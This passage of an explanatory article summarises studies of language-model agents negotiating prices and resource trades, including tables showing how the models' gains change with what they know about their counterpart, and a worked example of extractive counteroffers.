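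*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) reports a tournament of 15,000 price negotiations among five leading models. The most successful model, with the largest share of the gains and the highest agreement rate, opened far above cost and then conceded enough to reach deals. The most accommodating model was the worst buyer on both measures. Opening high and coming down gradually lets a seller respond to the buyer's limit without estimating it, since buyers who are willing to pay more tend to accept earlier. GPT-5's strong results against business students could likewise come from good bargaining habits, a good understanding of the counterpart, or both.

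Some failures to use known information disappear in stronger models. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, the prompts gave agents the formulas for their profits, but the weakest group of models still accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, while the flagship models never did. But more capable models didn't always get a larger share of the gains. Alibaba's flagship was highly capable but kept only 27% when it sold to flagships from other companies.

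### Tests with late-2026 models

Erdogan and colleagues tested ten models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, in a study from November 2026. In one game, two copies of a model traded two kinds of resource, and each had plenty of what the other preferred. The agents knew either how their counterpart ranked the resources or the exact value it placed on each. This is the share of the largest possible total gain that four of the models achieved:

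| Model | With rankings | With exact values |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |

Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 also achieved more with rankings alone than with exact values. The models that had nearly reached the maximum with rankings had little room to improve, but that doesn't explain why they did worse with exact values.

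Knowing more about the counterpart can reduce the two agents' combined gain, as an invented example shows. Suppose each agent values a unit of the resource it wants at 3 points and a unit of the one it has at 1. If they swap two units for two, each gains 4 points, for a total of 8. If the first agent instead gives one unit and gets two, it gains 5 points and its counterpart gains 1, for a total of 6. The counterpart still does better than with no deal, and an agent that knows the counterpart's exact values can see that the offer is just good enough to accept.

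Erdogan and colleagues call a counteroffer extractive if it raises the proposer's gain but lowers both the counterpart's gain and the total. GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 made more extractive counteroffers when they had exact values, trying to use that knowledge to get a larger share. The sellers in the car experiment did nearly the opposite, giving away what they knew the buyer wanted for too little in return.

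The effect was different again in price bargaining, where Erdogan and colleagues gave an equal split of the gains a score of 1 and a failed negotiation 0. A 90–10 split would score 0.36. In negotiations of up to six messages, agents knew either both sides' exact limits or only whether a profitable deal was possible. Knowing the exact limits raised GPT-6 Sol's average score from 0.71 to 0.83 but lowered Grok 4.7's from 0.71 to 0.17. Grok's agents proposed more balanced deals when they knew the limits, but the final results were much less balanced. A low score can still mean a good result for one side, such as a seller who takes 90% of the gains.

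In the trading game, both agents received the same kind of information. The results therefore show how these models bargain when each knows more about the other, but not whether one of them would get a better deal by knowing more than its counterpart. Repeating the car experiment with the same models would test that directly.
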